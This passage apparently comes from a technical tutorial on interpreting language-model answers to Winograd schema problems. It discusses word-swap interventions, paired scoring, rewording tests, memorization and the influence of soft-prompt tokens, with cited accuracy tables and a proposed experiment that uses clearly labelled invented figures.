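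Two controls make this account more convincing. In the first, the two sentences differed only by a synonym, such as *available* and *accessible*, and the swaps had no significant effect, so changing a word without changing the meaning was not enough to produce one. In the second, a grammatical control, Yamakoshi and colleagues hid the special word and made one noun plural, so that *weren't* or *wasn't* identified the referent. The information then took a more direct route, from the verb to the pronoun. Some of the same heads were involved, but often in different layers.

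A heatmap for the *successful* sentence would probably give *successful* a high score. The intervention also shows that replacing the word's information with that of *available* changes the answer, and it shows where in the model that information is at each stage. It doesn't require choosing a baseline, because it compares the word with the other word of the pair. At the special word's input embedding, both versions are ordinary sentences, but in later layers the swap combines vectors from two sentences, a mixture that normal text wouldn't produce.

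Swapping one site at a time misses duplicate sites, just as removing one soft token at a time misses duplicate tokens. If two heads work only together, the method still counts their contributions separately. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call their findings preliminary. They also traced the route using only the minority of pairs that ALBERT solved, so it may not explain much about how the model fails on the others.

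### Whether correct answers show commonsense

Even a correct answer, a sensible heatmap and a successful intervention don't establish that a model reasons about the situation, because it may be using a shortcut. In "the pie fell into the boat, but it was tasty", *tasty* is associated with *pie* regardless of what happened. A high score for *tasty* would be correct, since the word determines the answer, but the model would need only that association to answer correctly.

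Yamakoshi and colleagues checked for simple associations of this kind by choosing the noun whose embedding was closest to that of the special word. This method solved 15.5% of their pairs by one measure of closeness. It solved 9 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved, or 14%, which is about what one would expect if ALBERT's success were unrelated to such associations. The check can't detect more complex associations.

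Scoring both sentences of a pair together is a stricter test than counting single answers, because a model that ignores the special word can never get a whole pair right. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also used paired scoring, in a study of artefacts in Winograd data. In Yamakoshi and colleagues' results, the first column requires both answers to be right, while the second requires only that the special word shifts the model's preference in the right direction, even if one answer is wrong.

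| | Both answers right | Preference shifts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15.5% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% |
| ALBERT, largest version | 31.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 51.0% | – |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 67.3% | – |
| People | 94.1% | – |

Random guessing would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large did worse because they often gave the same answer to both.

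The gap between GPT-4 and people depends heavily on whether answers are scored singly or in pairs. With written reasoning, GPT-4 got 82% of single answers right and people got 87%, a gap of 5 points. On pairs, the gap was 27 points. The human figure combines about 20 judgements per sentence, so mistakes by a few people probably didn't change the overall choice. GPT-4's mistakes were probably more concentrated on particular sentences, where asking again gave the same wrong answer.

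Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, found an example of why single answers mislead. One version reads "Alice looked for her friend Jade in the crowd ..." The other replaces "has good luck" with "wears a red turban", so that *she* refers to Jade. BERT strongly preferred *Alice* in both versions, giving its most confident correct answer of all the examples on the first and its most confident wrong answer on the second. When Abdou and colleagues hid all the words that differ between versions, BERT still tended to favour whichever noun came second in the text.

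They also reworded 285 Winograd examples in seven ways that don't change the right answer. They changed the tense, number, gender or voice, added a relative clause or an adverb, or replaced the names and nouns. "Stability" in the table is the share of answers that stayed the same after rewording.

| | Accuracy on originals | Average accuracy after rewording | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
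| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa with extra training | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

BERT's accuracy hardly changed, even though almost a fifth of its answers did, because nearly as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. The extra training on about 40,000 similar problems made RoBERTa's answers as stable as people's. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether it also made the model better at reasoning, since people need no such training.

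Researchers can test a heatmap the same way, by changing the names Mark and Pete to John and Jad. The special word should keep roughly the same score, and each soft token should keep its role. Large changes would suggest that the original heatmap depended on details of the wording.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers pose the task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, compared six formats using the same pretrained models. In the format that RoBERTa's developers used, the model compares all the candidate nouns and picks the most probable. Switching from *SuperGLUE*'s yes/no format to this one raised development-set accuracy by 21.1% with RoBERTa and 10.5% with BERT.

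Liu and colleagues trained 60 models per format with different settings and random seeds. Within a single format, accuracy on the Winograd task had a standard deviation of 2 to 8 points. Changing the settings and seeds can therefore produce a difference as large as XPrompt's gain of about five points. A soft prompt might also improve accuracy mainly by teaching the model the format, for example how often to answer "another word". Its tokens would then matter for the task without improving commonsense reasoning.

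Memorization is harder to rule out. Abdou and colleagues point out that XLNet's training data included CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages that indexes an online copy of the original schemas. A model that has memorized both sentences of a pair could pass the paired test. Its map would highlight the special word, and swapping that word's information would change the answer, because that word distinguishes the two memorized sentences. New schemas are the best protection, and rewording helps if the model has memorized the exact text.

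The results in this section are from models released up to March 2023, so they don't measure what current systems can do. The original Winograd benchmark had lost much of its value even earlier. Yamakoshi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Davis, Morgenstern and others titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. High scores on the public sentences are now weak evidence of common sense by themselves.

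### A test that links soft tokens to words

A soft token can matter for Winograd answers in two ways that XPrompt's score doesn't separate. It can make the model respond more strongly to the special word, as T7 does in the worked example, or it can push towards one answer regardless of the word, as T12 does. Let $m_s$ be the margin of *Pete* over *another* with *skeptical*, and $m_t$ the same margin with *truthful*. Two quantities then describe the pair:

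$$D=m_s-m_t,\qquad B=\tfrac12\,(m_s+m_t)$$

$D$ is the effect of changing the special word, and $B$ is the general lean towards one answer. A researcher can measure both, block all attention to one soft token, and measure them again. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier table:

| Soft prompt | $m_s$ | $m_t$ | $D$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.0 | −4.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
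| T7 blocked | 0.6 | −2.4 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| T12 blocked | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 | −0.1 |

Removing T7 halves the special word's effect. Removing T12 leaves that effect unchanged but almost eliminates the lean towards *another*. The model still gets both answers right in each case, so accuracy would not show either change.

A full experiment could go as follows:

1. Write 200 new schema pairs and keep them off the internet. Make a reworded copy of each pair and a control pair that differs only by a synonym. The two sentences of a pair need the same number of tokens.
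2. Train five soft prompts on the *SuperGLUE* training examples with different random seeds.
3. Measure $D$, $B$ and the share of pairs with two right answers, using each trained prompt, its starting vectors and no soft prompt at all.
4. Block the soft tokens one at a time and then in random groups, so that duplicates don't go unnoticed.
5. Swap the special word's vector between the two sentences, one layer at a time. Repeat this with the most influential soft tokens blocked.
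6. Compute contrastive scores for the words and soft tokens, and check whether they predict the measured changes.

Step 4 needs little compute. With 20 soft tokens, blocking each one separately takes 21 forward passes per sentence, or 8,400 for the 400 original sentences.

If $D$ is already large without a soft prompt, the frozen model can use the special word by itself, and training may have added little more than the answer format. If $D$ is small without the soft prompt and large with it, the prompt helps the model use the word. Step 5 can then show where in the model it helps. For example, if blocking T7 doesn't change the effect of swaps in the first few layers but weakens it in later layers, T7 probably affects what happens to the word's information after that information has moved from the word's position.

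Ma and colleagues scored only the soft tokens, Yamakoshi and colleagues used models without a soft prompt, and Zhang and colleagues worked on mathematics problems. Together, these studies provide most of what is needed to measure how much a soft token changes the effect of the word that decides the answer, but none of them measured it.
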